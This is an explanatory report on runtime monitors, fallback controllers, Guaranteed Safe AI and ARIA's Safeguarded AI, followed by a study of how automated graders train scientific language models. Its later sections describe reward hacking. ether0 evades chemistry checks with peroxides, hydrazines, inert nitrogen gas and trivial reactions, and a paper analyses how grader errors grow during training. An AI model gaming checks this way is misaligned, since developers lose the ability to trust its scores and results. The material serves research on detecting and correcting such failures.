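A monitor is useful only if the system can do something safe after an alarm. Engineers have long paired an untrusted controller with a simpler, trusted one that takes over when a check fails, an arrangement called Simplex. ModelPlex adds a proof that the checks are correct. According to *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019), it also checks the physics, whereas Simplex monitors check whether the controls are safe.

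In ModelPlex, the fallback comes from the same proved model as the monitors. The fallback works well when the untrusted controller is at fault, because the physical system still behaves as the model predicts and the proof still applies. It works less well when the physical system departs from the model. On the wet road, the fallback is to brake hard, but the alarm goes off because the brakes are weak. In the water tank, the fallback is to close the valve, which does nothing if the valve has jammed open.

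Mitsch and Platzer acknowledge this and prove the fallback safe only if the real system stays within a known distance of the model. Without such a limit, they write, safety guarantees are impossible, and the fallback is the best available effort. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends the method to quantities that sensors can't observe. It adds that a monitor detects a fault in the physics only from its effects, and that recovery is certain only if the fallback could have taken over when the fault began.

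A fallback's independence from the main controller matters as much as its quality. Suppose the controller fails dangerously on one journey in a hundred, and the fallback fails one time in a hundred when it is needed. If the causes are unrelated, they fail together on about one journey in 10,000. If both fail whenever the road is wet, they fail together on close to one journey in a hundred, and the fallback adds almost no protection. A second insulin program that reads the same faulty glucose sensor as the first has this weakness, and so does a limiter built from the same equations as the simulator used to train the agent.

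Developers can make a fallback more independent by giving it a different sensor or a different way of acting, or by designing it to need less knowledge. For example, a rule that keeps a very large gap to the car ahead is safe for a wide range of brakes. They can also leave enough room for the fallback to work badly, which in the car example means starting to brake 44 metres away instead of 33.

A car can usually slow down and stop, but some systems have no simple safe state to fall back on. Stopping an insulin pump protects a patient from low glucose for a while, but the insulin already under the skin keeps acting, and after some hours without more, the patient's glucose rises dangerously. Switching off a power grid causes the blackout that operators are trying to prevent. For such systems, the fallback has to be a working controller with its own model and supporting evidence.

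A person is often the final fallback, as the trained drivers were on Interstate 24. People can notice things that no model includes, but they need time to understand what has happened. The Spanish operators had less than 90 seconds between the start of the voltage rise and the blackout.

### Guarantees that depend on a world model

The most ambitious use of a model is to prove before release that an AI system will stay within its limits. Guaranteed Safe AI, a 2024 proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues, aims to do this by combining a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. It is meant for powerful general systems as well as controllers for cars or grids.

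Dalrymple and colleagues' main argument is that tests alone can't justify high confidence in a system's safety. OpenAI's ChatGPT went through months of evaluation, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day. A self-driving car that has driven a million miles without trouble is probably safe on similar roads, but people may drive more aggressively around such cars once they get used to them. Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI today with bridge-building in the 1870s, when about a quarter of new bridges collapsed within ten years. Better theory later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade.

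The strongest guarantee is a proof that the system never breaks the specification in the world model. The verifier might instead give an upper limit on the probability of breaking it, or an estimate that approaches such a limit with more computation. Dalrymple and colleagues say that society should ideally choose the acceptable level of risk through collective deliberation, which would make this report's acceptability criterion a public decision.

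Everything the verifier proves is conditional on the world model. A simple inequality shows what this means:

$$P(\text{harm}) \le P(\text{harm} \mid \text{model holds}) + P(\text{model fails})$$

Suppose the verifier shows that the chance of harm is at most one in a million if the model holds. If there is a 1% chance that the model has left out something important, the overall upper limit on the chance of harm is still about 1%. A better proof can reduce the one-in-a-million figure but not the 1%, which depends on validation and monitoring. "Harm" here means harm as the specification defines it, so the result doesn't cover any harm that people forgot to specify.

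Critics doubt the second term can ever be small enough. Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that proofs are about symbols, not the world, and that nobody has models or measurements of human bodies or societies detailed enough to support strong guarantees. The grid failures described earlier partly support him, since engineers had designed those systems themselves and their models still failed to predict how the equipment would behave.

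The proposal's answer is that a world model must cover every effect that matters to the specification and, where possible, overestimate the range of outcomes, but needn't predict exactly what will happen. Dalrymple and colleagues want models to represent two kinds of uncertainty: risks with known probabilities, and cases where nobody can assign a probability and the model has to allow for every possibility. For example, a developer who doesn't know a car's braking rate might still be able to prove that the car is safe for any rate between 3 and 8 m/s². They also allow using several models at once.

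This answer is convincing when someone can set usefully narrow limits on what is unknown. That is probably possible for brakes, but it is harder for the Spanish grid. A model that allowed for any plausible relay setting would have covered the blackout, but it might also have ruled out many ordinary voltages, leaving operators with few ways to run the grid. Narrower limits would have required the actual settings, which control rooms often lacked, so setting the limits would have been harder than the proof.

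### ARIA's change of course

The largest attempt to put these ideas into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body that funds high-risk research. It began in 2024 under David Dalrymple, the proposal's lead author. At the launch, ARIA (2024) described a "gatekeeper" AI that would keep other AI agents within agreed limits for a particular use, such as balancing electricity grids or optimising clinical trials. The plan was to combine scientific world models with mathematical proofs.

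An early set of projects explored such uses. *ARIA SAGEflex* is about coordinating flexible electricity supply and demand at the edge of the grid. Groups of learning agents could do this at large scale, but the project's description says grid operators won't adopt them without safety guarantees. Another team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of how those chains operate.

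ARIA then changed the programme in two steps. In November 2025 it dropped a plan to give £18 million to a single organisation to develop specialised machine learning. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models had improved faster than he expected and would probably soon acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway. He also thought it more likely than not that none of the applicants would have been selected.

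In 2026 ARIA also cancelled the next funding call for physical applications and moved its main focus to cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* again cites the speed of progress. The programme had assumed that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, so a gatekeeper could become the normal way to use it. ARIA concluded that events had disproved this assumption and decided to work where reliable tools were most urgently needed. It said its confidence in the overall vision was unchanged.

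Nora Ammann succeeded Dalrymple as director. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, she adds that a timely international agreement to use gatekeepers had become less likely. ARIA had decided to spend the £18 million instead on tools that help AI agents write and check proofs. The plan keeps physical systems as a later goal and describes a main controller, a runtime monitor and a backup controller, with a certificate for how all three behave together.

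ARIA hadn't yet tried the approach on a large scale on grids or clinical trials, and none of these reasons is that it had failed there, so the programme provides little evidence either way. The objection about world models has less force in cybersecurity, because engineers build computers to follow precise rules. In an earlier American military research programme, formally verified software withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, including on a helicopter with people on board. Dalrymple's more practical reason for the choice was that results come faster in information technology.

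The new work may still benefit power grids. Dalrymple's leading idea in 2025 was a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections that grids, water systems and air traffic control now use. That would help keep attackers out of a control room, but it wouldn't show whether the operators' model of the grid was right.

As of December 2026, ARIA is accepting proposals for verified security software, which a separate team will try to break. The existing physical projects can run to their planned end, and a few may receive extensions. According to Ammann, whether there will be another call for applications in 2027 is still undecided. The programme is due to finish at the end of that year.

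## Can scientific models replace human graders in training language models?

Developers also use scientific models to train language models. The language model answers a scientific question, and a program built on knowledge of the field scores the answer. "Grader" is a more accurate name for this program than "verifier", the usual term in papers, because its scores can be wrong. In the earlier experiments where a language model wrote traffic and insulin controllers, the simulator's scores were used only to choose the best controller. In training, the scores change the language model itself, so a grader's mistake can affect how the model answers later questions.

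Two well-documented examples are rbio1 in biology and ether0 in chemistry. Both use a method called group relative policy optimisation. The language model writes several answers to the same question, the grader gives each one a score $r_i$, and the training program compares the scores:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

Training makes answers with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative $A_i$ less likely. If four answers score 1, 0, 0 and 0, the first has an $A_i$ of about 1.7 and the rest about −0.6. If all four score the same, the language model learns nothing from that question. Nobody rates the answers during training, but people have already chosen the questions and built the grader.

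### A small network that grades answers about genes

In *rbio1* (2025), Istrate, Milletari and colleagues trained a language model with three billion parameters to predict the effects of suppressing a gene. A typical question is whether suppressing one gene would change the activity of another in a given type of cell. A laboratory can answer this, but the some 20,000 human genes form about 400 million ordered pairs for each type of cell.

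The researchers tried three kinds of grader:

- Where an experimental result exists, an answer scores 1 if it matches the result and 0 if it doesn't.
- Where there is no result, a biological model estimates the probability that the activity changes, and the score depends on that probability.
- The third kind compares what the language model writes about the genes with the Gene Ontology, a public database of what genes do.

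The biological model in the main experiments is a neural network with two layers and 64 hidden units. The researchers trained it on experiments with three lines of human cells and used its predictions for a fourth line as scores. The full reward is:

$$r = r_{\text{format}} + r_{\text{mention}} + 2\,r_{\text{grader}}$$

The first two terms, each ranging from 0 to 1, reward a correct layout and reasoning that mentions the genes in question. If the network assigns a 70% probability to a change, then in the simplest version of the rule "yes" gets a grader score of 0.7 and "no" gets 0.3. With full marks on the first two terms, "yes" gets 3.4 in total and "no" gets 2.6.

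*Reasoning with cells*, the developers' announcement from the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, presents these graded rewards as a way to teach a language model about uncertain outcomes. However, dividing by the standard deviation removes much of the information about uncertainty. If two of four otherwise identical answers say "yes" and two say "no", $A_i$ is +1 for one pair and −1 for the other, whether the network's probability is 51%, 70% or 99%. The grader can therefore change the language model as much when it is nearly guessing as when it is nearly certain.

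The Gene Ontology grader has a different weakness, because it does not score the yes-or-no answer. It measures either the overlap in words or keywords between the database and the facts in the language model's output, or the probability the language model assigns to the database's own text. An answer that lists correct facts about both genes can score well even if its conclusion is wrong. In the experiments, training with this grader led the language model to identify more real effects but also to report more false ones. The grader worked best as a first stage, before training on experiments or on the network's predictions. In the opposite order, it lowered performance.

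### Simulated grades compared with experiments

Istrate and colleagues tested rbio1 on PerturbQA, a set of questions from experiments on four lines of human cells. Their published accuracy figures imply that about 14% of the questions have "yes" as the right answer. For 1,000 such questions, the figures work out as follows:

| Method | Real effects found, out of 140 | False alarms, out of 860 |
|---|---|---|
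| Language model before training | 74 | 417 |
| GEARS, a specialised prediction model | 25 | 3 |
| SUMMER, the best earlier method | 88 | 24 |
| rbio1 with the network as grader | 122 | 81 |
| rbio1 with experiments as grader | 122 | 49 |

Both rbio1 rows use a prompt that tells the language model to evaluate each step. Without that prompt, the first version finds 113 effects with 84 false alarms, and the second finds 116 with 52.

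Training on the network's predictions greatly improved the language model, which found as many real effects as the version trained on experiments but raised about two-thirds more false alarms. Istrate and colleagues consider a missed effect worse than a false alarm, and by that standard both versions beat SUMMER. A laboratory that can run only a few follow-up experiments might prefer SUMMER, because 79% of its "yes" answers are right, compared with 60% for rbio1 with the network as grader. The acceptable number of false alarms depends on a laboratory's budget and aims, so people have to supply this criterion too.

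The comparison slightly favours the version of rbio1 trained on experiments, because its training data covered all four cell lines, whereas the network had to predict results for a line missing from its own. When the researchers withheld the same line from both, the two versions performed about equally well. With only a fifth of the data, a random mixture of the two graders gave an F1 score (a measure that accounts for both missed effects and false alarms) of 0.72, compared with 0.64 for either alone.

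The network had learned from experiments, so the method avoids additional experiments but still depends on earlier ones. The main results also omit the network's own score on PerturbQA, so readers can't tell from them whether the language model became more accurate than the network that graded it or merely learned to put that network's predictions into words.

### How ether0 passed its chemistry checks

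The research organisation FutureHouse relied more on hand-written checks. *Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry* (Narayanan, Bou and colleagues, 2025) describes ether0, a language model with 24 billion parameters trained on more than half a million chemistry problems. Most answers are molecules written as text. An answer usually scores 1 if it has the right layout and passes every check, and 0 otherwise.

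A program can check some answers exactly. If the task is to design a molecule with the formula C₂₇H₃₇N₃O₄, it can count the atoms. But a molecule with the right formula may not be stable or useful, and training led the language model to answers that passed the checks in ways chemists didn't want. To use up oxygen atoms, the model inserted peroxides, groups with two bonded oxygen atoms that often make a molecule unstable. To make a molecule more soluble, it added hydrazines, which are reactive and often toxic.

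The developers tried to block such answers with hand-written rules, learned models and a standard score for how drug-like a molecule is, but during training the model learned to get around all of them. The developers then listed every ring, and every cluster of atoms within two bonds of a central atom, found in molecules that people had made. An answer now passes only if all its rings and clusters are on the list. This check rejects many answers, and it would reject a good molecule that contained a new kind of ring. It can also pass a molecule that contains only familiar pieces but is impossible to make.

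Latent Space's *Automating Science*, the notes to an interview with the chemist Andrew White, who helped develop ether0, describes further loopholes. For example, the language model proposed molecules with six nitrogen atoms in a row. The developers thought such molecules were impossible, but a paper in *Nature* that year showed that six-nitrogen compounds can exist under extreme conditions. The proposed molecules were still useless as drugs.

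In another task, the language model had to propose a reaction that would make a given molecule from purchasable ingredients. It began adding nitrogen gas, which is easy to buy and takes no part in the reaction. It then proposed acid-base reactions that moved a single atom, so the starting material was almost the same as the target. The developers finally compiled a huge catalogue of purchasable compounds and required every ingredient to be in it.

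Even then, many correct answers contained nitro groups, which are common in chemistry but usually unwelcome in drugs. The developers listed six features to avoid, including nitro groups and long carbon chains. They removed answers with these features from most of the design tasks in an intermediate training set. Then, in the last 50 steps of training, they gave a bonus to correct answers without them. The developers expressed their judgement about what makes a good drug candidate as a rule instead of rating individual answers.

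Two of the graders for the language model ether0 were learned models. One predicts solubility. The other, the Molecular Transformer, predicts the product of a reaction, and ether0's recipe counts as correct if the predicted product matches the target. On the team's separate test of predicting reactions, the Molecular Transformer was right 64% of the time, while ether0 reached 70%. The recipes may be easier to predict than those test reactions, but the grader can be wrong, so a high score for recipes shows only that the Molecular Transformer predicts they would work.

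ether0 did better than general language models and four human contractors on every task that required it to write its own answer. The tests used the same kinds of checks as the training, however, so they can't reveal an error that the checks share.

### Finding out why a grader is wrong

When the UVA/Padova simulator produced too few low glucose readings, its developers could identify the missing effect and add it to an equation. Similarly, a chemist can read ether0's list of unwanted features and object to one of them. Researchers can't correct the network that graded rbio1 this way, because its weights don't correspond to readable assumptions about cells. If an experiment contradicts one of the network's predictions, they can retrain it with the new result, but they can't look up the false assumption or easily tell which other predictions are wrong for the same reason.

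A white-box simulator might make a biological grader easier to inspect. *VCWorld* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) combines structured biological knowledge with a language model's reasoning to predict how a drug affects a cell. Its output includes the steps leading to the prediction and a proposed mechanism. The simulator outperformed earlier methods on drug benchmarks, and its proposed mechanisms agreed with public evidence.

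A biologist who finds a false step in such a grader's reasoning could reject its score. But a language model writes the steps, and they can sound convincing even if they are false or aren't the real reason for the prediction. The grader may also have learned from the same literature as the language model it scores, so both could make the same mistake, and training would reward it.

Explicit equations don't make a physics simulator accurate enough to grade answers. White considers two standard methods overrated: molecular dynamics, which follows atoms as forces move them, and density functional theory, which approximates the behaviour of electrons. He says researchers simulate water at 330 kelvin, about 57°C, to reproduce its behaviour at room temperature. Like the fitted efficiency of the simple machine described earlier, such an adjustment can hide an error. A language model trained against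 the simulator would learn that error along with the physics.

### When training amplifies an error

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) analyses what happens when a grader accepts some wrong answers and nobody corrects it. The paper assumes that the grader never rejects a correct answer, so if it accepts a share $p$ of answers and a share $q$ of those are wrong, the share of correct answers is $p(1-q)$. If training raises $p$ from 60% to 80% and $q$ from 30% to 50%, the reward rises by a third but the share of correct answers falls from 42% to 40%.

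Reward rises while correctness falls whenever

$$p\,\dot q > (1-q)\,\dot p$$

where a dot means the rate of change. The left side is the loss of correct answers as the accepted ones shift towards errors, and the right side is the gain from higher acceptance.

The simplest case is a single question with three possible answers: one correct, one wrong but accepted, and one rejected. Suppose training can adjust the probability of each answer separately. The logarithm of the ratio of accepted errors to correct answers, $z$, then changes at the rate

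$$\dot z = p(1-p)(2q-1)$$

The grader accepts two answers, one right and one wrong, and rewards them equally. The language model gives one of them more often, so that answer gets more reinforcement. The wrong answer's share therefore grows only if it is already above one half.

In a real language model, the answers share parameters, and learning one changes the others. Moya and colleagues derive a general formula:

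$$\dot z = p(1-p)\left[(\bar s_H - \bar s_G)\cdot(\bar s_G - \bar s_N) + q\,\lVert \bar s_H - \bar s_G \rVert^2\right]$$

Each $\bar s$ is the direction in which the parameters move to make one kind of answer more likely: correct ($G$), wrong but accepted ($H$) or rejected ($N$). The last term is never negative and grows with the share of errors. The first term can have either sign, and is positive if learning to give correct answers instead of rejected ones also favours accepted errors over correct answers. In chemistry, for example, learning to match an atom count might strengthen the tendency to add peroxides more than the ability to design a sensible molecule.

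With shared parameters, wrong answers that start as a minority can therefore become more common. In a small simulated problem, reward and correctness both improved when 10% of accepted answers were wrong at the start. When 30% were wrong, correctness rose and then fell, and when 50% were wrong, it fell throughout the recorded period. This supports removing bad answers before reinforcement learning begins, as the ether0 team did with unwanted chemical features. Those features returned during later training, so the team added the bonus.

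### How much auditing helps

Moya and colleagues also prove that the training record alone can't reveal these errors. If two chemists disagree about which accepted molecules are in fact acceptable, the questions, answers and scores are the same whichever chemist is right, so no program that reads only this record can tell which one is. No method can guarantee from the record alone that it will reduce errors without also reducing correct answers. Laidlaw and colleagues' guarantee for control tasks doesn't contradict this, because it adds an assumption about how well the proxy tracks the true reward.

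The missing information can come from audits, in which somebody checks whether an accepted answer is really correct. Simply training against the errors found this way can also suppress correct answers that resemble them. Moya and colleagues therefore remove the part of the correction that would slow the growth in acceptance:

$$\dot\theta = g_R - \lambda P_\perp \nabla p_{H_A}$$

Here $\theta$ is the language model's parameters, $g_R$ is the usual training direction, $p_{H_A}$ is the probability of the errors that auditors found, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction. $P_\perp$ keeps only the part of the correction at right angles to $g_R$. This part leaves total acceptance unchanged for the moment, so when it reduces errors, it increases correct answers by the same amount. The guarantee requires that audits cover all the language model's errors and that the correction is strong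 enough to outweigh the pressure towards them.

Researchers tested this on a language model with half a billion parameters. The model had to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules, but the grader checked only the last two digits. Each question included a hint with those two digits right and the earlier ones wrong, so copying the hint earned full reward. Before reinforcement learning, they trained the model on a mixture of 30% correct answers, 30% wrong answers that the grader would accept and 40% answers that it would reject.

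| Training | Correct answers on test questions |
|---|---|
| Grader only | 2.2% |
| Grader, with a quarter of accepted answers audited | 95.2% |
| Grader, with every accepted answer audited | 97.2% |

With the grader alone, 99.4% of answers passed. A developer who looked only at that figure would have thought the training a success.

Auditing a quarter of accepted answers worked almost as well as auditing all of them, probably because nearly all the errors were of one kind. Training that discouraged copying the hint in some answers also discouraged it in the rest. In ether0, by contrast, peroxides, nitrogen gas and acid-base reactions were separate loopholes, and correcting one might not help with the others. The audits in the experiment were also free and always right, because a program had the full answer.

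Auditing molecules would take far more work. In ether0's last stage of reinforcement learning, the language model wrote about 1.3 million answers. If half of them passed, auditing a quarter of those would take more than 160,000 expert judgements. The ether0 developers instead looked at the answers, noticed a pattern and rewrote the check, which takes less work when a loophole is easy to recognise. Their stricter checks can also reject correct answers, which the theory assumes never happens.

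### What the scores leave out

Graders like these can test whether a claim fits existing measurements or whether a molecule has a plausible structure, but not whether anyone should have the answer. A chemical weapon can pass such tests because it can have the right atoms and a familiar structure. Narayanan, Braza and colleagues (2025) therefore gave their language model, ether0, separate safety training so that it would generally refuse to design internationally controlled compounds. The developers of rbio1 likewise say that it still needs guardrails against questions outside its expertise.

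A grader that checks only the final answer also doesn't measure honesty. *Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* (2026) points out that such a grader gives the same score to an honestly derived answer and one taken from a stolen answer key. ether0's reasoning became stranger with longer training, mixing languages and inventing words such as "reductamol". When the developers filtered reasoning with Arabic characters out of an intermediate training set, Cyrillic characters appeared in the next stage, so they added a filter for many alphabets. Some chemists found the reasoning helpful, while others found it too alien to use. The intensive training also removed the original language model's ability to hold a conversation, which none of the chemistry checks measured.

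People still have to judge these qualities, and a better model of chemistry wouldn't change that. Their judgements can also be poor proxies. When White's team asked people to rate scientific hypotheses, the ratings reflected tone, specific facts and how easy an idea was to act on, but not how much the world would change if the hypothesis were true. The team switched to recording which discoveries people clicked on or downloaded, but an exciting title could raise those numbers too.
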